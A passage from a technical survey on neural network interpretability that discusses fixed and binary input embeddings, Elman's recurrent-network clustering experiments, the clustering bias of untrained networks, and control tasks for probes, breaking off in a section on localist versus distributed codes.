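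Kocmi and Bojar also found that a trainable table can end up practically fixed. Starting the table with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 0.01 raised the language model's perplexity to 76.95, close to the result for a frozen random table. They suggest that such large random numbers are too hard to reshape, so the network stores what it learns in later layers and uses the table as a strange "multi-hot" index. A test of grammatical analogies, such as car is to cars as apple is to apples, supports this. After training, the table that started small answered 19.4% correctly, and the one that started large answered 0.3%. A lack of structure in a learned table may therefore result from its starting scale, even if the network has learned that structure in later layers.

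### Pretrained vectors

Word2vec trains a small network to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word, and keeps the resulting vectors. Certain differences between these vectors are nearly parallel, so king minus man plus woman is close to queen. GloVe is another widely used set of word vectors. According to Kocmi and Bojar, the standard English word2vec vectors were trained on 100 billion words of Google News and the GloVe vectors on 6 billion words.

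A network with a frozen word2vec table has all of this before training begins. In Kocmi and Bojar's analogy test, the standard word2vec vectors scored 81.3% on questions about meaning and 70.7% on questions about grammar, while the table their language model learned from a small random start scored 6.9% and 19.4%. A clear gender direction in the hidden states of a network with word2vec inputs therefore most likely comes from the Google News text used to train those vectors. A "pretrained" table may also be partly random. Kocmi and Bojar, for example, gave small random vectors to words missing from the ready-made sets.

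In *Fix your classifier*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) trained a language model with fixed input and output vectors on a text collection with about 33,000 different words. The model was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what its state keeps. Random orthogonal vectors gave poor results. Fixed word2vec vectors gave a perplexity of 81.2 with 89% fewer parameters than the fully learned model, which reached 74.1. They also found that fixing the output layer of image classifiers barely reduced accuracy. They suspect that words, unlike image categories, need vectors that reflect their similarities. Because they fixed the language model's input and output together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the worse performance came from fixing the input.

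Freezing the input vectors can also help. *Improving Low Compute Language Modeling with In-Domain Embedding Initialisation* (2020) describes small language models whose input vectors were pretrained on additional text about the same subject. The researchers froze these vectors because training updates only the vectors of words that occur in the training text. The vectors of words found only in the additional text would stay the same, and the two groups would no longer be consistent with each other. Random starting vectors did considerably worse than pretrained ones once the vocabulary included rare words.

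### Binary codes and the numbering of tokens

A binary code writes the token's ID in base 2 and uses the digits as the input vector. For token $t$, digit $j$ is

$$c(t)_j=\left\lfloor t/2^j\right\rfloor \bmod 2$$

Writing each token's ID in binary takes $\log_2 V$ digits, rounded up, for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Every token gets a different code, but two codes overlap wherever both have a 1 in the same place. With four digits, 7 is 0111, 8 is 1000 and 15 is 1111. Tokens 7 and 8 are adjacent in the vocabulary but share no 1s, while 7 and 15 share three.

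These overlaps are large compared with those of random vectors. Two typical 16-digit codes each have about eight active digits and share about four, so their dot product is about 0.5 after rescaling to length 1. A training step on one token therefore changes a linear layer's response to other tokens, on average, by about half as much as its response to the trained token, and in the same direction. Repeating the code to fill a wider vector doesn't change this, because it multiplies every dot product by the same number. Subtracting the average code removes most of the common part but leaves overlaps of typical size $1/\sqrt{16}=0.25$, as for random vectors in 16 dimensions.

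Whether the overlaps mean anything depends on how the tokens are numbered. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which adds each new token to the end of the vocabulary, so IDs follow the order of the merges. According to *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), frequency in the tokenizer's training text mostly determines that order. The tokenizer in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) has its IDs sorted directly by frequency, from most to least frequent.

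A low ID often means a common token, but there are exceptions. Single characters or bytes come first however rare they are. A later merge can also make an earlier token rare. In an example from *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), merging "th" and "e" removes the token "th" from every "the". According to *Train It and Forget It* (2025), the vocabulary alone doesn't record the order of merging, unlike the separate list of merges. Developers can also renumber tokens without changing how the tokenizer splits text.

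Binary codes depend on how the tokens are numbered, unlike one-hot inputs and learned tables. If a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens is numbered from most to least frequent, the leading binary digit is 1 only for the rarest third, so a single input coordinate marks those tokens. If a probe then finds word frequency in the hidden states, that information may have come from the designer's numbering.

### A language model with 16-digit inputs

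The largest test of binary inputs so far is *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (Bochkov, October 2026). Bochkov trained five transformers with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters, each on 100 billion next-token predictions. The vocabulary had 49,152 tokens, so each token's binary code needed 16 digits. Bochkov repeated each code 128 times to fill the model's width of 2,048. Every model also had a separate, trainable output table.

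One model had an ordinary learned input table, and another used the plain binary codes. A third used recoded inputs, in which each new digit combines at least four of the old ones, so each token still has a distinct code but its code overlaps with those of different tokens than before. The fourth used the plain codes and had one extra transformer block, which restored about two thirds of the parameters removed with the input table. For the fifth, Bochkov rescaled the codes to a common, much shorter length.

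The table gives the final accuracy in percent. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible of four continuations. In PIQA, it chooses between two answers to a question about physical common sense, and in LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage.

| Input | HellaSwag | PIQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 57.79 | 72.69 | 47.72 |
| Plain binary code | 52.40 | 70.51 | 42.75 |
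| Recoded binary code | 51.44 | 71.16 | 42.29 |
| Plain code, extra block | 52.85 | 70.46 | 42.85 |
| Normalised binary code | 53.34 | 71.49 | 44.52 |
| Guessing | 25 | 50 | – |

All four models with fixed inputs learned a good deal of language. The learned table still beat the best fixed input on all three tests, by 4.45 points on HellaSwag, 1.20 on PIQA and 3.20 on LAMBADA. The PIQA gap is not much larger than the standard error of one score, which is about 1 point. On HellaSwag the standard error is about 0.5 points, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain that gap.

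The learned table's advantage also grew during training. From about halfway through to the end, its lead on LAMBADA rose from 3.28 to 4.97 points over the plain code and from 1.47 to 3.20 over the normalised code. All five models had short training runs by current standards. SmolLM2-1.7B, an outside model of similar size that supplied the tokenizer, trained on about 11 trillion tokens and scores 67.51% on LAMBADA. Bochkov's results don't show whether the gap would keep growing over a run that long.

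Recoding had little effect on the scores. It lowered HellaSwag by about 1 point and LAMBADA by about half a point, and raised PIQA slightly. In the recoded inputs, no single digit equals any digit of the original ID. If the plain codes had helped mainly by marking rare tokens in the leading digit, recoding should have lowered the scores more. This is only one recoding, though, and Bochkov didn't test arbitrary renumberings of the vocabulary.

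Normalising had a clearer effect. A plain code with eight active digits becomes a vector of length $\sqrt{128\times8}=32$, while the normalised version has length 0.905. A very long starting vector could make the first blocks' additions to the residual stream relatively small. The normalised model beat the plain one on LAMBADA by 1.80 points at the halfway mark and by 1.77 at the end. But normalising also removes the variation in length between plain codes, which ranges from about 11 for one active digit to about 44 for fifteen, so it is unclear which change helped. The normalised model scored lower than the plain one on OpenBookQA, a science quiz (35.0% against 38.0%), and finished with a higher perplexity on Wikipedia text than the model with the extra block.

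The main weakness is that Bochkov trained each of the five models only once, so the standard errors reflect uncertainty from the test questions but not variation between training runs. The study also lacks a comparison with frozen random vectors. Bochkov suggests giving each token 16 fixed random numbers, repeated and scaled in the same way, which would show whether the binary pattern matters. A full-width random table would show how much the restriction to 16 dimensions hurts performance. Without these comparisons, the effect of freezing the input can't be separated from the effect of this particular code.

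### Smaller models and the claim that frozen inputs are better

Fixed inputs had done slightly better in Bochkov's smaller studies. In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026), Bochkov trained three models of about 500 million parameters for each kind of input. The average perplexity on held-out text was 2.44 for learned inputs, 2.36 for plain codes and 2.39 for recoded ones, though the models with recoded inputs had slightly less training. Repeated runs with the same input differed by more than 4%, so the 3% difference between learned inputs and plain codes could be chance. In Bochkov's *Growing Transformers* (2025), single runs of nine-layer models gave training perplexities of 3.77 for a learned table and 3.72 for 16-digit codes.

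Bochkov's *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) makes a much stronger claim. Bochkov drew each token as a small image of its characters, compressed the image into a vector and froze the vector. A model with these "glyph" vectors scored 22.29 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and professional subjects, while the same model with a learned embedding table scored 11.37. Bochkov attributed the difference to "representational interference", in which a learned table has to capture both a token's form and its meaning, and the two tasks supposedly hinder each other.

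The scores don't support that explanation. Both models scored below the 25% that guessing would give on MMLU's four-option questions. A score of 11.37 more likely reflects a problem with how the model gave its answers, or how the test scored them, than a lack of knowledge. Some frozen models in the same paper did just as badly. On the astronomy questions, two with frozen glyph vectors and a different tokenizer scored 8.0 and 5.1, below all three models with learned tables.

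In the October 2026 comparison, the MMLU difference disappeared. The learned model scored 25.32% and the plain binary model 25.88%, both about chance. The learned model scored higher on most of the tests where the models did clearly better than chance, including two sets of school science questions. If interference exists, it was too weak to cancel the benefit of a learned table in those models.

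Glyph vectors aren't free of structure either, although Bochkov calls them non-semantic. They cluster by token length, and tokens with similar spelling can have similar images. Bochkov also trained a model with frozen images of random black-and-white noise instead of glyphs, and it learned too, but took 5 to 10 times as long. So some property of the glyph vectors helped the network learn faster.

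### Arithmetic from fixed inputs

In modular arithmetic, researchers know which structure a network needs, so they can check whether a fixed code already contains it. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a feed-forward network to add modulo 113 on four kinds of input. The network generalized only after the delay known as grokking when its inputs were one-hot vectors or vectors from an OpenAI text-embedding model. With binary codes, it improved steadily on new pairs of numbers. With sine and cosine inputs, it learned the training pairs and the new pairs at the same time.

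Nanda and colleagues found those sines and cosines in a learned embedding table. In a network that receives them as input, the same Fourier analysis would only recover the encoding the designer chose.

Binary codes didn't remove the delay for multiplication. This is probably because the sum of two numbers below 113 wraps around at most once, so the order of the numbers remains useful, whereas a product can wrap around as many as 111 times.

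In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97, using a frozen table of random 128-dimensional input vectors. The model still learned to add, subtract and multiply, again after a delay. The frozen table can't contain learned waves, but the researchers found a similar wave pattern in the trained output table.

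A random table is hardly a restriction here. With 97 numbers and 128 dimensions, the random rows are almost certainly linearly independent. For any table $T$ that the network could use, there is then a matrix $W$ with

$$EW=T$$

and the first trained layer can learn that matrix. A language model with 49,152 tokens and a width of 2,048 has no such freedom. Some rows must be combinations of others, which the first linear layer cannot undo.

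Furuta and colleagues also froze tables that a network had learned on another operation. A table learned on addition sped up learning to subtract but hindered learning to multiply, even when the training set contained 90% of all pairs. For multiplication, the addition table was therefore worse than a table of random numbers. Nguyen's work on discrete logarithms suggests that this is because multiplication requires waves that follow the logarithm, and a table with a few strong waves that follow numerical order leaves little else for later layers to use.

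### What an inspector gains and loses

The main benefit of a fixed table is that each token's starting vector is known. In Bochkov's example of a token with eight active digits, anyone can write down its 2,048 input values before training and list every token that shares a given digit with it, and the list stays correct after 100 billion predictions. With a learned table, both the starting vector and the later processing change during training, so it's harder to tell which of them caused a change in the hidden states. Bochkov proposes tracking the length of the residual vector during training and comparing it with the size of the update each block adds for the same token. The paper reports no such measurements, and its other ideas for interpretability are also mostly proposals.

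A fixed table also narrows down where learned similarities can be. If two tokens have nearly orthogonal random input vectors but similar hidden states in the same context, later computation produced the similarity. With pretrained inputs, this conclusion requires first checking whether the original vectors were already similar.

Binary codes also make probes somewhat more informative. A linear probe on a 16-digit code has only 16 weights and a constant, far too few to memorize which of 49,152 tokens are nouns, as a probe on one-hot vectors can. If a probe for nouns fails on the codes and succeeds on the hidden states, the layers in between have made the property easier to read. Even untrained layers can do this to some extent, so the result still needs a control.

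However, fixing the embeddings removes the evidence that training would leave in the rows. An inspector can no longer use short rows to identify tokens that never occurred in the training text, because the designer set every row's length. The first weights are also harder to interpret than with one-hot inputs. A linear layer's response to a binary code is the sum of its responses to the active digits, so its response to token 15 is the sum of its responses to tokens 7 and 8, whatever the three tokens mean. Most digits are active for about half the vocabulary, so the weights attached to one digit don't describe any particular word.

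A trained output table can still hold token-specific structure, as it did in the arithmetic networks. The output table in each of Bochkov's models has about 100 million trainable parameters, as many as the learned model's input table. An inspector could start with a word's row in the output table to find out what such a model learned about that word.

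## Recurrent networks: telling learned structure from structure supplied with the input

If a network with one-hot inputs develops similar hidden states for "cat" and "dog", the similarity didn't come from the input vectors. Since about 1990, researchers have used this argument to show that recurrent networks can learn word classes and grammar from word order alone. But a network's architecture can also produce such similarities before any training, and so can the way researchers average its hidden states.

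### Elman's word experiment

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in a stream of simple sentences. The vocabulary had 29 nouns and verbs. Elman represented each word as a one-hot vector with 31 entries, assigning positions at random and leaving two unused. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from templates such as "human noun, eating verb, food noun". Elman joined these sentences into an unbroken stream of 27,354 words. The network had 150 hidden units and trained on six passes through the stream.

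No network could predict this stream exactly, because several words can follow "woman smash". Elman therefore compared the network's outputs with the frequencies of the possible next words, which he counted from sentences that were identical up to that point. The average cosine between the two was 0.916, where 1 would mean identical proportions.

He then froze the weights, ran the stream through the network again and recorded the hidden state at every word. He averaged the states for each word, which gave 29 vectors of 150 numbers. He then arranged the vectors in a tree using hierarchical clustering, which joins the closest vectors first and then joins the resulting groups.

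The tree had one main branch for nouns and one for verbs. The verbs divided into those that require a direct object, those that never take one and those that sometimes do. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, with smaller groups for humans, large animals, small animals, food and breakable things.

Elman argued that these classes came from word order. He assigned the one-hot vectors at random, so nothing in the input marked "woman" as a noun. The only other information in training was which word came next. The network had no access to meanings, so it could group "cookie" and "sandwich" as food only because they occur in the same places. The program that generated the sentences used these classes, so the tree recovered categories that Elman had built into the text. This made the result easy to check, though ordinary text is much less regular.

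### Letters with named features

In another experiment in the same paper, the input code itself contained classes. Elman represented six letters by six features, loosely modelled on speech sounds:

| Feature | b | d | g | a | i | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consonant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vowel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interrupted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
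| Back | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Voiced | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The consonants came in random order, and each was followed by its own vowels, as in "ba", "dii" and "guuu". A network with 20 hidden units learned to predict which vowels would follow and how many, but it couldn't predict the next consonant.

Because each output unit stood for a named feature, Elman could examine the error feature by feature. The error for Consonant stayed low throughout, which showed that the network had learned when a consonant was due. The error for High rose when a consonant was due, because d is high and b and g are not. With one-hot letters, an observer would have to notice that the outputs for b, d and g rose together to see that the network expected a consonant.

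The same code would make clusters of hidden states much harder to interpret. Any two consonants differ in at most two features, as do any two vowels, but a consonant and a vowel differ in at least three. Clustering the six input vectors alone would separate consonants from vowels, so finding that separation in the hidden states would be weak evidence of learning. The timing is better evidence, because no letter's features encode how many vowels follow a consonant.

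### Clusters without learning

The one-hot words avoid this problem, but Elman's averaging of hidden states introduces another. In a footnote, he reports Tony Plate's warning that such averages can form clusters even without learning. A hidden state depends on the preceding words as well as the current one. Words of the same class tend to follow the same kinds of words, so the preceding words contribute similarly to their averages.

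A toy network shows the effect. Suppose its state after the current word $w$ and the previous word $p$ is

$$h=c_w+\tfrac12\,r_p$$

where all the vectors $c$ and $r$ are random, have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. (Random vectors with many dimensions come close to this.) Suppose also that the text alternates between a noun, cat or dog, and a verb, eat or run, with all combinations equally common. The average state for cat is then

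$$\bar h_{\text{cat}}=c_{\text{cat}}+\tfrac14\left(r_{\text{eat}}+r_{\text{run}}\right)$$

The average for dog has the same second term as the average for cat, so the distance between them is √2 ≈ 1.41. The average for eat has a different second term, and its distance from the average for cat is √2.25 = 1.50. Clustering would group the nouns together and the verbs together, even though the network has learned nothing.

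Elman responded to Plate's warning with the check that the footnote recommended, clustering all the individual states instead of the averages. Every occurrence of a word fell in that word's own branch, and the branches joined as before. This shows that averaging alone did not create the tree.

However, it doesn't show that training did, because the untrained toy network would pass the same check:

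| Two individual states | Distance |
|---|---|
| cat after eat, cat after run | 0.71 |
| cat after eat, dog after eat | 1.41 |
| cat after eat, dog after run | 1.58 |
| cat after eat, either verb after either noun | 1.58 |

Occurrences of the same word are closest to each other, and occurrences of "cat" are closer on average to those of "dog" than to those of either verb. The missing control is the same analysis of Elman's network before training.

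The verb groups in Elman's tree are better evidence of learning. An untrained network's state depends only on the current word and earlier ones, so it can group words only by what comes before them. Whether a verb takes an object shows only in the words after it. In Elman's templates, intransitive verbs such as "think" and perception verbs such as "smell" both follow only human nouns, yet the tree gives the intransitive verbs their own group. Plate's effect doesn't explain that division, but training does, because the two kinds of verb require different predictions.

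A later experiment gives similar evidence for grammatical number. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) trained a network with 70 hidden units on sentences that included relative clauses, using 23 items encoded as one-hot vectors. Because networks in pilot studies had failed when they received the full mixture of sentences from the start, Elman began with simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones to 75% over four stages. On new sentences, the average cosine between the network's predictions and the true probabilities was 0.852.

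Elman then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most, to compare two sentences:

- boy who boys chase chases boy
- boys who boys chase chase boy

The sentences differ in the first word, share the next three and differ again at the main verb. Along the second component, the states stayed apart during the shared words and came together at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer mattered for prediction. In an untrained network with small weights, the states would probably move closer during the shared words and separate again at the main verb. The trained network showed the opposite pattern, which suggests learning, although Elman chose this component after examining several.

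### A word the network had never seen

Elman also tested the trained word network on a new word, "zog", with a bit pattern that hadn't occurred in training. He generated another 10,000 sentences with "zog" in place of "man", ran them through the frozen network and clustered the averaged states. "Zog" clustered with the human nouns, where "man" had been. Elman compared this to people guessing the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its context.

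The one-hot code makes it possible to work out where zog's position came from. If zog used one of the two spare entries, its column $c_{\text{zog}}$ of $W_x$ received no gradient during training and kept its random starting values. When zog appears, the hidden state is

$$h_t=g\left(W_h h_{t-1}+c_{\text{zog}}+b\right)$$

where $g$ is the nonlinear function of the hidden units. The column can't contain anything the network learned about human nouns. Only the term $W_h h_{t-1}$, the network's response to the preceding words, can place zog near them.

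This fits Elman's explanation that the network expects a word like "man" in certain contexts. But "zog" occurred in exactly the same contexts as "man", so Plate's effect would also pull the average for "zog" towards the human nouns, even if $W_h$ were random. Two further tests could separate these explanations. One is to substitute "zog" for "man" in the untrained network. The other is to check whether the trained network makes the same predictions after "zog" as after "man", which a clustering tree doesn't show.

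The example also shows why it helps to examine the input weights as well as the hidden states. The hidden states alone suggest that the network has learned zog as a human noun, but the column of input weights for zog would show that it had never been trained, much as short rows in an embedding table reveal unused tokens. If the input were a pretrained vector, it could already resemble the vector for man, and it would be harder to tell how much of the similarity in the hidden states came from context.

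### Grammar states in hidden states

Artificial grammars allow a stricter test, because researchers know exactly what a network needs to remember. In 1988, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network on strings from a grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber had used to study human learning. Each letter had its own input unit. A string starts at node 0, and each letter leads to another node:

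| Node | Possible next letters and the nodes they lead to |
|---|---|
| 0 | T to 1, P to 2 |
| 1 | S to 1, X to 3 |
| 2 | T to 2, V to 4 |
| 3 | X to 2, S to 5 |
| 4 | P to 3, V to 5 |
| 5 | End of string |

In the string TXXVV, the first X leads to node 3, where the next letter can be X or S. The second X leads to node 2, where the next letter can be T or V. A network that used only the current letter would have to make the same prediction after both Xs.

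The network had only three hidden units and trained on 60,000 strings. When tested on 70,000 random strings, 0.3% of which were grammatical, it accepted every grammatical string and rejected all the others. Its hidden states clustered by node, regardless of which letter had just occurred, so states that followed P, T or X were grouped together if the letter had led to node 2.

*Graded State Machines* (1991), a longer paper by the same researchers, reports that such a close match is the exception. A network with 15 hidden units passed the same test after less training, but only two nodes of the grammar had a single cluster. The network split the others according to how it had reached them, although this made no difference to the correct prediction. Someone counting clusters would therefore find different "states" in two networks that both recognize the grammar perfectly.

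### What an untrained recurrent network already contains

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also clustered hidden states before training, using a smaller grammar. The states already formed a separate cluster for each letter, with subclusters that depended on the preceding letters. After 100 passes through the training strings, the states for letters with similar predictions had moved together, and most of the information about earlier letters had disappeared. By about 700 passes, the states for different uses of the same letter were again separate, and the distances between states had more than doubled.

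Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, argued that these clusters have little to do with learning. He ran all the Reber strings of up to eight letters through a network with two hidden units and random weights. The states clustered clearly by the last two letters, which always determine the node in this grammar. For example, X after T or S leads to node 3, while X after X or P leads to node 2. Each cluster therefore belonged to a single node, and a suitable output layer could label the clusters correctly. Kolen concluded that the most cited discovery about recurrent networks was "a property independent of its training".

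Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain why this happens. Many recurrent networks start with small weights, so each update brings any two states closer together if they receive the same input. Suppose each update multiplies their distance by at most $C$, where $C$ is less than 1. If two sequences share their last $r$ symbols, their hidden states $h$ and $h'$ satisfy

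$$\|h-h'\|\le C^r\sqrt N$$

where $N$ is the number of hidden units and each unit's activation lies between 0 and 1. The states of sequences with the same recent symbols must therefore be close together, whatever the symbols mean.

The networks in the paper's experiments had 16 hidden units and starting weights between −0.5 and 0.5. For random weights of this size, $C$ is typically at most about 0.58. Two states can start at most 4 apart. After five shared symbols they can be at most about 0.26 apart, and after ten, at most about 0.017.

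To measure how much training adds, Tiňo and colleagues divided the hidden states of an untrained network into clusters and counted which symbol followed each cluster in the training text. They used these counts to predict the next symbol, without changing the recurrent weights. The table shows the average surprisal of these predictions on new text. Lower is better, and guessing evenly among the four symbols scores 1.

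| Data | Clusters from the untrained network | Fully trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in a laser's activity | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Nested strings such as 1243 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

For the laser, the untrained states already gave most of the improvement over guessing. Training mattered more for the nested strings, whose second half repeats the first in reverse order, with 3 for each 1 and 4 for each 2. The best possible score there is about 0.48, so training closed roughly four fifths of the remaining gap. The researchers recommend comparing every trained recurrent network with an untrained baseline.

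Recurrent networks with random recurrent weights can also do well on tasks like Elman's. In *Learning Grammatical Structure with Echo State Networks*, Tong, Bickett and colleagues (2007) trained only the output weights of such networks, called echo state networks. These networks predicted the next word in a simple grammar about as well as Elman's type of network, so good predictions alone don't show that training organized the hidden states. Tepper found that an echo state network couldn't fully learn another grammar, which had dependencies over varying distances.

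Kolen's conclusion is too strong for the network with three hidden units. An untrained network can form clusters that each contain states for only one node, but nothing would make it bring different clusters for that node together. The trained network grouped states after different letters because they required the same prediction. In the network with 15 hidden units, some nodes still had several clusters, so the clusters are less clear evidence of learning.

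The LessWrong post *transformers resist their own architecture* argues that repeated transformer layers tend to push token vectors into clusters and eventually collapse them together, and that trained weights resist this. If so, researchers also need to compare clusters in a transformer's hidden states with those in an untrained copy.

### Pretrained inputs and untrained encoders

If someone repeated Elman's experiment with word2vec inputs, the vectors for "cat" and "dog" would already be similar, and even a network with random weights would pass on much of that similarity to its hidden states. A probe that identified nouns from those states might only be recovering information that was already in the input vectors.

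The simplest control is to train the same probe on the input vectors alone. If the probe identifies nouns equally well there, its success in a later layer doesn't show that the network learned about nouns. If it does better in the later layer, the improvement could still come from neighbouring words, which even an untrained recurrent network mixes into its states. The next control is to train the probe on the states of an untrained network with the same input vectors. Giving the untrained network random input vectors instead shows how much a probe can achieve without any pretrained information.

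Zhang and Bowman (2018) made an early version of these comparisons in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They trained probes with one hidden layer to identify parts of speech from the states of LSTMs, which were then widely used for language. Their untrained LSTM also had random word embeddings. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent when trained on all, a tenth or a hundredth of the labelled sentences.

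| What the probe received | All data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random embeddings | 90.2 | 88.3 | 79.1 |
| Trained embeddings | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Untrained LSTM, first layer | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| Trained language model, first layer | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| No probe: each word's most frequent tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |

Probes trained on all the data did about as well on random embeddings as on trained ones. A random vector still identifies its word, so the probe can memorize that "the" is a determiner. Probes on the untrained LSTM scored only 3 points lower than those on the trained language model, because the untrained LSTM's state also retains information about the neighbouring words. When Zhang and Bowman trained probes to identify a nearby word from a hidden state, the probes did better on the untrained LSTM than on any trained one.

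With 1% of the data, the probes had far fewer examples to memorize, and the trained model led the untrained one by about 20 points. Trained embeddings also led random ones by more than 10 points, which suggests that similar vectors helped the probe with words that had few or no labels. This comparison is better evidence of learned grammatical structure than the 96.7% alone.

Training doesn't always make grammar easier to read from a network. Zhang and Bowman also trained autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input. When the probe was trained on all the available data, it predicted parts of speech slightly less accurately from even the best autoencoder than from the untrained LSTM. Copying a sentence requires the identity of each word but not necessarily its grammatical class.

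An untrained network still receives learned information if its inputs are pretrained. *No Training Required* (2019) built sentence vectors from pretrained word vectors using random projections, random LSTMs and echo state networks. All three untrained encoders gave surprisingly good results in sentence classification. Comparing a trained encoder with this baseline shows what training the encoder adds to the information already in the word vectors. Zhang and Bowman's baseline removes that information as well.

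### Random labels for the probe

Another control keeps the same network but changes the labels the probe is trained to predict. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag, so "cat" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. They drew the tags in the same proportions as the real ones and trained the same type of probe on both sets of labels.

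No grammatical rule can predict the random tags, so the probe has to identify the word and memorize its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones, which is different from the selectivity of a single hidden unit. If both accuracies are high, memorization could explain the probe's success.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, an LSTM language model. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on randomly assigned ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on real tags, but the second had far more capacity to memorize each word's tag. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units barely affected accuracy on real tags but lowered accuracy on random tags to 80.6%.

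For a linear probe on the three versions they compared, the accuracies were:

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM with ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

On real tags, ELMo's second layer scored only 0.3 points higher than the untrained network. But word identities were harder to recover from the second layer, so its score is less likely to come from memorizing words. The untrained network still had a selectivity of 20.6. ELMo's pretrained word vectors can help a probe recognize real grammatical classes even when the LSTM is untrained, so high selectivity doesn't show which part of a system learned those classes.

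The comparison with the untrained network gave a clearer result for relations between words. A probe trained to find the word that each word depends on grammatically scored 79.9% on the untrained network and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer. The word vectors alone provide less of this information, because the same word can depend on different words in different sentences.

The input code also affects the control. With one-hot inputs, a linear probe can learn the random tag of every word it has seen. It may do worse on the real tags, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but has the same one-hot vector in both uses. Selectivity at the input layer could then be negative.

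Researchers have criticized control tasks for this difference between random and real tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" would always have the same control label, so pure memorization is the best strategy for the control but not for the real task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that learned prompts for a language model was 74.48% accurate on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe, although the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. They attributed this to the language model's own states, which can help with the random labels, so success on the control isn't due to the probe alone.

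### Controls in recent work

Control tasks remain in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applied Hewitt and Liang's method to part-of-speech data by giving each distinct word a random tag. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes and treats high selectivity as evidence that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Even if the representation does encode the property, the property may have come from the input vectors.

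The random labels should match whatever shortcut a probe might use, which may not be word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching (copying a hidden state from the model's written reasoning into another run of the model) will succeed. Patching works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by recognizing a state's position.

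One control in that study therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by recognizing the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which tests whether the probe can distinguish successes from failures there. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

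These controls make position an unlikely explanation, but both use the trained model, so they don't isolate what the layers learned. One way to test that would be to compare the trained model with one that keeps the trained embedding table but has random weights in all later layers. Randomizing the table as well would show how much of the result depended on learned token vectors.

The table matches each input code with the control most relevant to the finding.

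| Input code | Finding | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot words | Averaged hidden states form word classes | Cluster individual states, and repeat the analysis before training |
| One-hot word with an untrained input column | A new word joins an existing class | Make the same substitution in an untrained network, and compare predictions after the word |
| One-hot letters | Hidden states match the nodes of a grammar | Compare with clusters from an untrained network |
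| Letters with named features | Hidden states separate consonants from vowels | Cluster the input vectors alone |
| Fixed random vectors | A probe finds parts of speech | Use an untrained network and fewer labelled examples |
| Pretrained vectors | A probe finds parts of speech | Probe the vectors alone, then an untrained network that receives them |
| Learned embedding table | A probe finds a property in a later layer | Give each token a random label, and randomize the later layers with and without the trained table |

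## When single hidden units can be read

Clustering and probing both combine many hidden units. Hidden units would be easier to inspect if each stood for one thing, as each one-hot input unit does, but training doesn't necessarily preserve that arrangement. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures*, notes that networks trained to map the sounds of words to their meanings typically form no hidden units for particular words, even when every speech sound has its own input unit.

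Readable units sometimes form. Much of the evidence about when they form comes from models of human short-term memory, in which a recurrent network has to hold several letters or words at once.

### Why blended patterns can be ambiguous

Suppose a network holds two words in memory by adding their patterns over four hidden units. The table compares an invented distributed code with a localist one.

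| Held in memory | Distributed code | Localist code |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| dog | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 |
| eat | 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| run | 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 |
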